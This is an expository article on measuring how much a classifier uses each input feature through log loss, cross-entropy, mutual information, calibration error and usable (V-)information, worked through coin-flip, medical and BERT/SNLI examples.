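# Measuring how much a classifier uses each input feature with log-likelihood and cross-entropy

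## Log loss, entropy and mutual information

Cross-entropy is a score for classifiers, which are programs that use facts about a case to estimate which of several categories it belongs to. The log-likelihood is the same score with its sign reversed. People mostly use cross-entropy to judge a classifier as a whole, but it can also help measure how much each input matters to the classifier.

Suppose a hospital model reads a patient's age, blood pressure, smoking history and thirty laboratory values, and outputs a 12% probability of a heart attack within ten years. Someone who has to repair the model, or decide which laboratory tests to stop paying for, wants a number for how much the model uses each input. Information theory provides a common unit for these numbers, the bit, so that a cholesterol reading can be compared with a yes-or-no answer about smoking.

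A classifier predicts a category, the label Y, from input features X1, X2 and so on. For a case with feature values x, every classifier discussed here gives each possible label y a probability q(y|x), and these probabilities add up to 1.

### A running example

Suppose the label Y is a fair coin flip. Feature X1 matches Y 90% of the time, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and X3 is a fair coin flip independent of the others. The model uses only X1, giving probability 0.9 to the label that matches X1 and 0.1 to the other label.

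It's a toy, but real data sets also contain duplicate columns and useless ones, and real models also ignore some of their inputs.

### Log loss, in bits and nats

The log loss on one case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\ell(y, x) = -\log q(y \mid x)$$

A model that gave the true label probability 1 has a log loss of zero. When X1 is right, the model in the example gave the truth 0.9, and its log loss is 0.152 bits. When X1 is wrong, the truth got only 0.1, and the log loss is 3.322 bits. The average over cases is the cross-entropy:

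$$\mathrm{CE} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y \mid X)\right]$$

Here the mean log loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. The mean log-likelihood is therefore −0.469 bits, where "likelihood" means the probability a model assigns to the observed data. Lower log loss is better, but authors differ on the sign of scores in general. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximise, while most recent work treats it as a loss to minimise, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

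The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used base 2 for bits, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey, and base e for "natural units", now called nats. One bit is 0.693 nats. Machine-learning software usually reports log loss in nats, so it would show 0.325 for the model in the example. For a classifier that gives each side of a fair coin probability one half, it would show 0.693, which is 1 bit.

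### Entropy and conditional entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at a feature:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Here p denotes the true probabilities and q the model's. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is also the lowest cross-entropy a forecaster can reach by giving the same probabilities every time. For the fair coin, H(Y) = 1 bit.

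Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the feature is known:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x, y) \log p(y \mid x)$$

In the example, either value of X1 leaves a 90/10 split between the labels, so H(Y|X1) = 0.469 bits. Shannon interpreted this quantity as the number of bits per label that an observer who knows the true labels must send to correct the errors of someone who has only X1. For long sequences, about 469 bits per thousand labels are enough to correct all but a tiny fraction of the errors, and no scheme can do it with fewer.

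The model's cross-entropy was also 0.469 bits because the probability it states, 0.9, is the true frequency. A model whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies is called calibrated. *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a classifier outputs, for each value of a discrete input, the label frequencies found in a finite data set, its cross-entropy on those data equals the conditional entropy of the labels given that input.

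### The price of wrong probabilities

Now suppose the model had been timid and given only 0.6 to the label that X1 indicates. Its cross-entropy would be 0.795 bits. An overconfident version that said 0.99 would come out at 0.677. Both are worse than 0.469, although all three models read the same feature and favour the same label every time. The excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a stated distribution q lies from the true distribution p:

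$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. It is 0.326 bits for the timid model and 0.208 bits for the overconfident one. It isn't a distance in the usual sense, because swapping p and q changes its value. Predicting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.449 bits, while predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9 gives 0.326. When the model uses input features, we compute the divergence for each x and average the results. Cross-entropy then equals conditional entropy plus this average divergence.

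### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

For X1 this gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The sum on the right also gives 0.531, by averaging 0.848 bits for each of the 90% of cases where X1 and Y agree and −2.322 bits for each of the 10% where they disagree. X2, a copy of X1, also has a mutual information of 0.531 bits with Y, and X3 has none. The definition puts no limit on computation, so encoding the label in a cipher too hard to break in practice doesn't reduce a feature's mutual information with it.

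A witness who reports coin flips correctly 90% of the time delivers less than the 0.9 bits per flip that many people would first guess. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 fair binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the errors gives 990 bits a second, but the line delivers only 919, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. If the line outputs pure noise, it delivers no information, yet half the symbols still match by chance, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second.

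Often the features already in the model matter as well. Conditional mutual information is what X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z:

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

In the example, I(Y;X2|X1) = 0 because X2 is a copy of X1 and adds no new information. I(Y;X1|X2) is also 0, even though X1 is the only feature the model uses. Total information obeys the chain rule I(Y;X1,X2) = I(Y;X1) + I(Y;X2|X1), which here is 0.531 + 0. If the features are taken in the other order, the chain rule assigns the 0.531 to X2.

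Partial overlap has the same effect, so a feature's strength on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. The blog post *Conditional mutual information is just log-loss gain* (2026) simulates two bell-curve features that both push a yes-or-no label towards yes, and varies how strongly they correlate. With no correlation, the second feature adds 0.084 nats (0.12 bits) of information about the label to what the first provides. This contribution falls to zero as the second feature approaches a perfect copy of the first. Over the same range, the second feature's own AUC rises from about 0.71 to about 0.85, because it increasingly duplicates a good predictor. AUC is the chance that a feature ranks a random yes case above a random no case.

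### Why not just use accuracy?

Accuracy, the share of cases where the most probable label is the true one, is easier to explain than log loss, entropy or mutual information, and it is what most researchers report. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two general machine-learning conferences, more than half of the surveyed papers used accuracy to evaluate binary classifiers, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

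Accuracy has a serious defect as a measure of features because it ignores any change in confidence that leaves the most likely label the same. Say 10% of patients have a disease, and a blood marker splits the patients into two equal groups with risks of 18% and 2%. The best guess for every patient is "healthy" with or without the marker, so accuracy is 90% either way. But a doctor would want to know which group a patient is in. The marker reduces the cross-entropy of the best forecast by 0.058 bits, from 0.469 to 0.411.

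Adding a useful feature to a model can lower its accuracy. Harrell (2017), in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, simulated 400 people whose outcomes depended strongly on both age and sex. Both features were important according to a likelihood-based test, but the most accurate model left sex out. A model with no features, which predicted "yes" for everyone, was right 57.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model that used sex alone.

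Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Log loss is strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because forecasters can misreport their probabilities without lowering their expected score, as long as they still rank the same outcome as most likely. For example, the 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 versions of the coin model all score 90%.

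Log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, are both strictly proper. Harrell says statisticians use the Brier score more often because it is easier to interpret. Log loss, however, adds up across independent events, because their probabilities multiply and logarithms turn the product into a sum. A model that gives 0.9 to each of two independent true labels gives 0.81 to the pair, and the pair's log loss, 0.304 bits, is twice 0.152. The total log loss on a data set of independent cases is thus minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole column of labels. The logarithm is also the only strictly proper score, up to the choice of unit, under which the score for a joint prediction always splits into a score for one part plus a score for the other part given the first. This property is the basis of the chain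 rule, without which it would be much harder to talk about dividing a total among features.

If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, its average log loss is infinite, however good its other predictions were. People also disagree about which decisions the score should reflect. Suppose a user acts whenever the predicted probability passes some threshold, which depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy measures the harm from errors at a single threshold, one half, while log loss adds up the harm over all thresholds, with extra weight on those near 0 and 1. Critics in medicine have objected to scores that cover all thresholds, because these include some no clinician would use, so the paper offers a version of log loss restricted to a plausible range. That seems sensible for choosing a model to deploy in a clinic,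 but it doesn't help with measuring information, because the link between log loss and entropy holds only over the whole range.

### Two meanings of "use"

Saying that a model uses a feature can mean that the feature improves the predictions or that it changes them. In the running example, X1 does both. Flipping X1 moves the predicted probability of heads between 0.9 and 0.1, and because X1 is usually right, these changes bring the predictions closer to the truth. A feature can also change the predictions without improving them. For example, a worse model might raise or lower its probabilities slightly depending on X3, the unrelated coin, which would only make its predictions less accurate.

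Log loss compares predictions with true labels, so it is directly relevant to improvement. It is less clear whether it can also measure dependence. For example, the copy, X2, carries 0.531 bits about Y, exactly as many as X1, but changing X2 alone never changes the model's output.

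## What a classifier's log loss says about the information it extracts

A classifier's log loss is easy to compute from its predictions and the true labels. Mutual information is much harder, because its definition uses the true probabilities, and outside toy examples nobody knows them. The link between them is the split of cross-entropy into conditional entropy and average divergence, which the last section gave without proof. To derive it, take the log loss on a single case, then add and subtract the logarithm of the true probability:

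$$-\log q(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Now average over all cases. The first term on the right becomes H(Y|X), by definition. For the second, hold x fixed and average over the labels, which occur with probabilities p(y|x). The result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so averaging over x as well gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[D(p(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid X))\big]$$

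The log-loss gain, G, is how far a model's expected log loss lies below that of the best constant prediction, which is H(Y). Subtracting both sides of the identity from H(Y) gives

$$G = I(Y;X) - \mathbb{E}_X\big[D(p(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid X))\big]$$

Divergence is never negative, so the gain can't exceed the mutual information. A gain of 0.3 bits therefore means that the features carry at least 0.3 bits about the label. The gain equals the mutual information only for the Bayes classifier, which outputs the true conditional probabilities for every combination of feature values that can occur. A gain of zero could mean that the features carry no information about the label or that the model fails to use it.

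This is the variational bound from Barber and Agakov's *The IM Algorithm* (2003). "Variational" means that an adjustable distribution q replaces one that is too hard to compute. The paper studies noisy communication channels, in which an encoder turns a source into a signal and a decoder estimates the source from the signal. A classifier corresponds to the decoder, with the label as the source and the features as the signal. Some of the lower bounds in the paper's simulations were negative, which is correct but uninformative because mutual information is never below zero.

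*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) presents a matching upper bound alongside the lower one, but computing it requires the probability density of the features given the label. For the hospital model, that would mean knowing how age, blood pressure and thirty laboratory values vary together among people who go on to have heart attacks. In practice, log loss therefore gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and estimating that bound from a finite sample introduces further error.

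### Comparing two models

The guarantee disappears when someone subtracts the log loss of one model from that of another. Suppose one model uses features Z and a second uses Z and X. The drop in log loss from the first to the second is

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}[D_{Z}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{XZ}]$$

where the two D terms are the models' divergences from the truth. *Conditional mutual information is just log-loss gain* takes its title from the case where both are zero. Otherwise the drop can be too large or too small, because the smaller model's errors count in favour of the added feature.

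For example, suppose X1 is a copy of X2, so it adds no information. The first model reads only X2 and gives probability 0.6 to the label X2 indicates, while the second reads both features and gives that label 0.9. Log loss falls from 0.795 to 0.469 bits, but the 0.326-bit difference is entirely due to the first model being underconfident. Anyone who compares models with and without a feature should put as much effort into the model without it as into the model with it.

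### What the output keeps and what it loses

A model can extract less than the mutual information because it doesn't use some of the information in its features, or because it assigns the wrong probabilities based on the information it does use. These faults need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them.

Write f(X) for the probabilities that a fixed model outputs. Since f(X) varies from case to case, it has its own mutual information with the label, I(Y;f(X)). Now put all cases with the same output into one group, and let C be the actual label frequencies in a case's group. Repeating the derivation above with f(X) in place of X gives

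$$G = I(Y; f(X)) - \mathbb{E}\big[D(C \,\|\, f(X))\big]$$

The last term is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated model. And because the model computes f(X) from X, the chain rule gives

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y; f(X)) + I(Y; X \mid f(X))$$

The last term is the information about the label that remains in the features once the model's output is known. The model discards this information. The mutual information between features and label is therefore the sum of the gain, the calibration error, and the discarded information.

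Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) derive a split of this kind for all proper losses in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. They call the discarded part the grouping term because the model gives the same prediction to cases whose true risks differ.

Adding a flag to the running example shows how a perfectly calibrated model can discard information. On half the flips the flag is up and X1 is always right. On the other half the flag is down and X1 is right 80% of the time. Overall X1 is still right 90% of the time, so a model that ignores the flag and gives 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, with a gain of 0.531 bits. But X1 and the flag together carry 0.639 bits, so the model discards 0.108 bits. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a more extreme case, in which a model gives 0.5 to everyone although the true probability varies between 0.9 and 0.1 with its feature. That model is also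 perfectly calibrated, but it discards all the information in the feature.

Discarded information is the hardest of the three parts to measure because it depends on the true probabilities given all the features. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest replacing these with the predicted probabilities of a powerful reference model, which is reasonable, though the estimate is then only as good as that model.

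### The forecasters' version

Meteorologists had a similar decomposition for the Brier score by 1973. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. The expected score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For log loss, uncertainty is H(Y), resolution is I(Y;f(X)) and reliability is the calibration error.

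The name "reliability" is confusing, because a large reliability term means an unreliable forecast. *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory* (Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen, 2010) offers a more intuitive reading, in which resolution is correct information and the reliability term is wrong information. The log-loss gain is then the correct information minus the wrong information.

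A calibrated model has no wrong information to subtract, and its log loss can be predicted without labels because it equals the average entropy of the model's own predictions. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, define the information content of a calibrated yes-or-no predictor as 1 bit minus this average entropy. (They mostly work with variance, which is easier to handle in their proofs, and treat entropy in an appendix.) They prove that a calibrated predictor's information content is lower than the Bayes classifier's by exactly the average divergence between the true and predicted risks. A calibrated predictor's mean log-likelihood is its information content minus 1 bit, so the two rise and fall together.

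Their application is lending. A credit score could give each applicant in group A a 0 or 1 chance of repaying, always correctly, and give everyone in group B a 0.5 chance. A lender who requires a 0.7 chance of repayment would then accept every creditworthy applicant from A and nobody from B, although half of B would have repaid. The score's information content is 1 bit for A and zero for B, but a calibration check would miss this difference because the score is calibrated for both groups.

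This shortcut fails for models that aren't calibrated. If the coin model gave a probability of 0.99 to the label that X1 indicates, the average entropy of its predictions would be 0.081 bits. The model's information content would appear to be 0.919 bits, far more than the 0.531 bits that X1 carries.

### How overconfidence hides information

The table shows how the coin model's results change with the probability it gives to the label X1 indicates. All amounts are in bits except accuracy and temperature, which the next part explains.

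| Probability given | Accuracy | I(Y;f(X)) | Calibration error | Log-loss gain | Temperature that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.326 | 0.205 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.208 | 0.323 | 2.09 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.002 | 3.14 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.860 | −0.329 | 4.19 |

Like accuracy, I(Y;f(X)) stays the same throughout, because X1 can be recovered from the output. Only the calibration error changes, and at 0.9999 it exceeds the information the model has extracted.

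A constant prediction of one half has a log loss of 1 bit per flip. In ten typical flips, X1 is right nine times. On each of those nine flips, the log loss of the model that gives 0.9999 is almost 1 bit lower than the constant prediction's, or about 9 bits lower in total. On the tenth flip, the model's log loss is 13.3 bits, which is 12.3 bits higher than the constant prediction's. Over all ten flips, the model's total log loss is therefore about 3.3 bits higher.

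Flipping X1 moves the 0.999 model's predicted probability of heads from 0.999 to 0.001, yet the model's gain is only 0.002 bits. Someone who measured the use of X1 by the gain might therefore conclude that the model barely uses it. As models in this family become more confident, their output always depends more strongly on X1, but the gain first rises and then falls sharply.

Bröcker points out that when forecasts are miscalibrated, a proper score may not rank the better-informed one first, even if that forecast contains all the information in the other. The coin model that gives 0.9999 has a worse log loss than a model that ignores its features and always gives one half.

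Weijs and colleagues consider the extreme case of a forecast stated as a certainty. It predicts a river flow of 200 cubic metres per second, and the flow turns out to be 210. Taken literally, the forecast gave the true flow a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite. Hydrologists would still call it a good forecast. Weijs and colleagues explain this by saying that users implicitly recalibrate. Someone who hears that the water will stop 10 centimetres below the top of the embankment still allows for some chance of a flood.

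### Should one recalibrate before measuring?

Temperature scaling explicitly makes the adjustment that those users make mentally. Most neural classifiers compute a score for each label, called a logit, which a function called softmax turns into a probability. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on data they held back from training.

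With two labels, this amounts to dividing the log-odds by the temperature. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 4.595. The correct odds are 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.197. Dividing 4.595 by 2.197 gives the temperature of 2.09 in the table. After scaling, every row has a gain of 0.531 bits.

As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. It also leaves I(Y;f(X)) unchanged, because the original and scaled outputs correspond one to one. So it can reduce the calibration error, but it can't recover information the model has discarded. In the example with the flag, no temperature would recover the missing 0.108 bits.

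A single temperature can't repair every calibration error either. Suppose the coin model gave 0.99 to heads when X1 indicated heads, but only 0.6 to tails when X1 indicated tails. The first prediction needs a temperature of 2.09 and the second needs 0.18. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that one temperature removes all of a linear model's calibration error when two equally common classes have bell-curve features with the same spread, provided the model's weight vector points at least roughly in the right direction. If one class is more common, the correction also needs a constant shift.

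More generally, they prove that the calibration error is the amount by which the best possible relabelling of a model's outputs would lower its loss. For log loss, I(Y;f(X)) is therefore the gain after the best relabelling. In practice, we can estimate it by fitting a relabelling on one set of held-out data and measuring the gain on another. The fitted relabelling is never quite the best one, so the expected gain after this recalibration is still a lower bound on I(Y;f(X)).

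During training, a network can go on extracting information while its log loss gets worse. Berta and colleagues tracked a neural network as it learned to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set into ten categories. The calibration error and the rest of the loss reached their lowest points at different times. Compared with the version that had the lowest validation loss, a later version had a higher loss before temperature scaling but a lower one after it.

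The likely effect of recalibration depends on the model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the deep networks of its day were badly overconfident. Berta and colleagues say that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated, but tend to lose that calibration when developers fine-tune them with repeated passes over a smaller data set.

Recalibration can also increase the log loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tried it on the German Credit data, a standard set of loan applicants, using a flexible correction that only had to preserve the order of the predictions. The test log loss fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression, but it rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the average of the two models. In theory the best correction never increases the loss, but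 one estimated from limited data can. Temperature scaling is less likely to do this because it fits only one number.

If people will act on the probabilities as stated, the raw gain is the right measure, since any overconfidence will hurt them. The gain after recalibration is better for measuring how much information about the label reaches the output. It seems sensible to report both, since the extra work is small and a wide gap between them suggests that a low raw gain may reflect the model's confidence more than its features.

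### Gain over what?

So far the baseline has been the best constant prediction, which gives each label a probability equal to its overall frequency. Two other common baselines can give very different results.

One baseline is the uniform prediction, which gives all K labels the same probability and has a log loss of log K. Garg and colleagues use it implicitly when they measure from 1 bit. For a fair coin, it gives the same result as the label frequencies. But for the blood marker for a disease that affects 10% of patients, the gain is 0.058 bits measured from the label frequencies and 0.589 bits measured from the uniform prediction. A model with no features that always predicted 10% would get 0.531 of those 0.589 bits, just from knowing that the disease is uncommon.

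The other baseline is the model's own average prediction. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses it to measure a fixed model, and uses the best constant prediction to measure what an ideal model could achieve. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the label frequencies, so the two baselines are the same. They are also the same for some miscalibrated models, including all the overconfident coin models, because their errors on heads and tails cancel.

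They differ when a model's average prediction doesn't match how common the label is. Suppose a model uses the blood marker but predicts every risk 20 percentage points too high, giving 38% and 22% instead of 18% and 2%. Its log loss is 0.606 bits. Always predicting its average, 30%, would give 0.637 bits, so the model is 0.031 bits better than that baseline. But it is 0.137 bits worse than always predicting the true rate of 10%. The difference between the two results, 0.168 bits, is the divergence between the true rate and the average prediction.

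The average prediction is a natural baseline for measuring what a particular model gets from its features, because it is the model's forecast with every feature averaged out. But the gain is a lower bound on mutual information only when the baseline is the label frequencies. With either of the other baselines, part of the gain can come from the baseline being a poor forecast.

### Dividing by the label's entropy

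A gain in bits is hard to judge without knowing how uncertain the label was to begin with. Dividing the gain by H(Y) gives the proportion of that uncertainty the model removes. The calibrated coin model removes 53% of the uncertainty about the flip, and the blood marker removes 12% of the uncertainty about the disease. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a model that does worse than always predicting the label frequencies scores below zero. The proportion is the same in bits or nats because the unit cancels.

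Statisticians know nearly the same quantity as McFadden's pseudo-R-squared, a common summary of logistic regressions. It is 1 minus the ratio of two log-likelihoods, that of the fitted model and that of a model with only a constant:

$$R^2_{\text{McFadden}} = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{model}}}{\log L_{\text{constant}}}$$

Dividing both log-likelihoods by the number of cases and reversing the sign gives the model's average log loss and the entropy of the label frequencies in the sample. The formula then equals the gain divided by H(Y). Software usually computes it on the data used to fit the model, which makes it too high as an estimate for new cases.

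Forecasters call such ratios skill scores. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft criticises their growing use for probability forecasts, partly because a forecast's initial conditions are uncertain. A perfect forecast can be an unfair standard. In the coin example, even the Bayes classifier reaches only 53%, because the features don't contain the rest of the information about the label. A score of 53% could therefore come from a model that extracts all the available information or from one that misses half of it.

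Normalising by H(Y) can also reverse comparisons between features that predict different labels. A label that occurs in 1% of cases has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so a feature that provides 0.04 bits about it scores about 50%. A feature that provides 0.4 bits about a fair coin flip, ten times as much, scores only 40%. Normalising does not change the order of features when one model uses them to predict one label, because H(Y) is the same for all of them.

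## Information usable by a family of models

A log-loss gain describes one particular model, which may be badly trained or calibrated. Mutual information doesn't depend on any model, but it counts information that no real model could extract, such as a label encrypted with a cipher too hard to break. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a quantity between the two, the log-loss gain of the best model in a chosen family, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain design. The paper named it V-information, where V stands for the family, and many later papers call it usable information.

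### The definition

A predictive family V is a set of models from which a forecaster may choose. Each model f accepts either a feature value x or an empty input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every label. Write f[x](y) for the probability it gives to label y. The family's conditional entropy is the lowest expected log loss its models can achieve with the features, and its entropy is the lowest they can achieve without them:

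$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big] \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

Here "inf" is short for infimum, the lowest value that the models reach or approach. For example, when a label is perfectly predictable, increasing the weights of a logistic regression brings its log loss closer to zero without ever reaching it.

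Usable information is the difference between the two entropies:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$$

The arrow shows the direction of prediction. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but usable information can differ greatly. For example, two large primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product, so for a family limited to fast computations, the primes hold far more usable information about the product than the product holds about the primes.

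In the coin example, each feature's usable information for the family of logistic regressions equals its mutual information with Y, because a logistic regression on a single two-valued feature can express the true probabilities.

### Freedom to ignore the input

Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If a model in the family outputs a set of probabilities for some input, the family must also contain a model that outputs those same probabilities for every input, including the empty one. A forecaster who would predict better without X can therefore ignore it.

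Without optional ignorance, usable information can be negative. For example, a family might contain only one model, which gives 0.9 to the label that X3, the unrelated coin, indicates, and gives each label 0.5 when the input is empty. Its expected log loss is 1.737 bits with X3 and 1 bit without it, so X3 would appear to carry −0.737 bits of information. Optional ignorance adds a model that always gives each label 0.5. The best expected log loss with X3 is then also 1 bit, so the usable information is zero, as it should be for an unrelated coin.

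With this condition, usable information is never negative, and it is zero whenever X and Y are independent. Most neural networks satisfy the condition, because training can set the weights on an input to zero.

Optional ignorance doesn't guarantee that usable information stays below mutual information. For example, suppose a family has three models. One gives 0.9 to the label X1 indicates, or to heads if the input is empty. The other two ignore their input, and one always gives 0.9 to heads while the other always gives 0.9 to tails. This family satisfies the condition. Its best log loss is 1.737 bits without X1 and 0.469 bits with it, so X1 would have 1.268 bits of usable information about a coin flip whose entropy is only 1 bit. The excess arises because no model in the family can assign 0.5 to each label, which makes the baseline loss too high.

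A family that can predict the label frequencies avoids this problem, and any classifier with an adjustable constant term can do so. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, simply put H(Y) in the definition in place of the family's own entropy. Either way, the three quantities then fall in order for any model in the family:

$$G \le I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \le I(Y;X)$$

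Adding models to such a family can only raise its usable information or leave it unchanged.

### Mutual information and R-squared as special cases

If the family contains every possible function from inputs to probabilities, it contains the Bayes classifier, and usable information equals mutual information.

A much smaller family gives R-squared, the share of an outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. Here the outcome is a number, such as blood pressure, and each model predicts a bell curve with a variance of one half whose centre is a linear function of X. The log loss of such a prediction, in nats, is the squared distance between the outcome and the centre, plus a constant. Without X, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the average squared distance is the variance of Y. With X, it is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The constant cancels in the subtraction,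 so

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unexplained}} = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

Mutual information thus reduces to R-squared, up to a scale factor, when the forecaster can only make linear predictions with a fixed stated uncertainty.

### How processing can create usable information

No calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. This result, called the data processing inequality, makes sense for communication lines but is awkward for machine learning. Engineers spend much of their effort turning raw inputs into better features, yet mutual information shows no gain from that work.

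Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a public-key cipher. Anyone with unlimited computation could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, or the reverse, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. But the encrypted text has almost no information that a family of ordinary text classifiers can use, while the plain text may have plenty. Decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it can make information usable by these classifiers.

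The same thing happens without any cipher. Let A and B be two fair coins, and let the label be "yes" when they differ. Together they determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A logistic regression gets zero usable bits from A and B, because neither coin alone helps predict the label and a weighted sum can't express "these two differ". Adding a column that records whether the coins differ raises the usable information to 1 bit.

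In a medical imaging study, Lu and colleagues inserted artificial lesions into brain scans, degraded the scans to imitate a cheap low-field scanner, and trained a network to restore them. They then trained other networks, with two to six processing modules, to detect whether a lesion was present. In one setting, the restored scans gave more usable information than the degraded ones to networks with fewer than four modules, but less to larger networks. Restoration had done some of the processing that the small networks couldn't do, but it had also removed detail that the large networks could use. Lu and colleagues computed usable information on the training images, which can overestimate it for a large network, but the same reversal appeared in AUC on separate test images.

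### Scores for single cases

Usable information is an average over cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for one case with input x and true label y:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. Here g′ is the family's best model with the input, and g is its best model without it. In the coin example, PVI is 0.848 bits when X1 is right and −2.322 bits when it is wrong.

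Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To estimate the scores, they fine-tuned it, which means continuing the training of an existing model on new data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the training cases, with inputs and labels.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, but replace every input with an empty string. This copy can learn only how common each label is.
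3. For each held-out case, take the log-probability that each copy gives to the true label. Subtract the empty-input copy's figure from the other's.
4. Average these differences to estimate the usable information.

Training may not find the best model in the family, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge for large language models in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. The estimate is too low if the first copy falls short of the best model, and too high if the empty-input copy does. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, removes the second risk by using the label frequencies in the training data as the baseline. It also splits its comments into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so every comment is scored by a model that wasn't trained on it.

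A negative PVI means that the model would have done better on that case without the input. One cause is a wrong label. The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) data set contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Each pair is labelled according to whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). One premise describes a laughing woman in a colourful outfit, and its hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing." This pair is wrongly labelled as entailment and has a PVI of −7.9 bits. Some correctly labelled pairs also have low scores because they are hard, so a low score is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove it wrong. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses the same scores to decide which examples to remove from a large training set.

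The score also depends on the rest of the data. "That was great!" would have a positive label in a collection of either restaurant reviews or film reviews, but its PVI would generally differ between the two because their best models differ.

### What BERT can get from parts of the input

Researchers can estimate how much a model family could learn from one aspect of the data by changing the inputs before training. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for SNLI by shuffling the words, or by keeping only the hypothesis, only the premise, or only the words that the two sentences share. The table gives the mean PVI in bits for each true label. For comparison, three equally common labels have an entropy of 1.585 bits.

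| True label | Original | Shuffled words | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Shared words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

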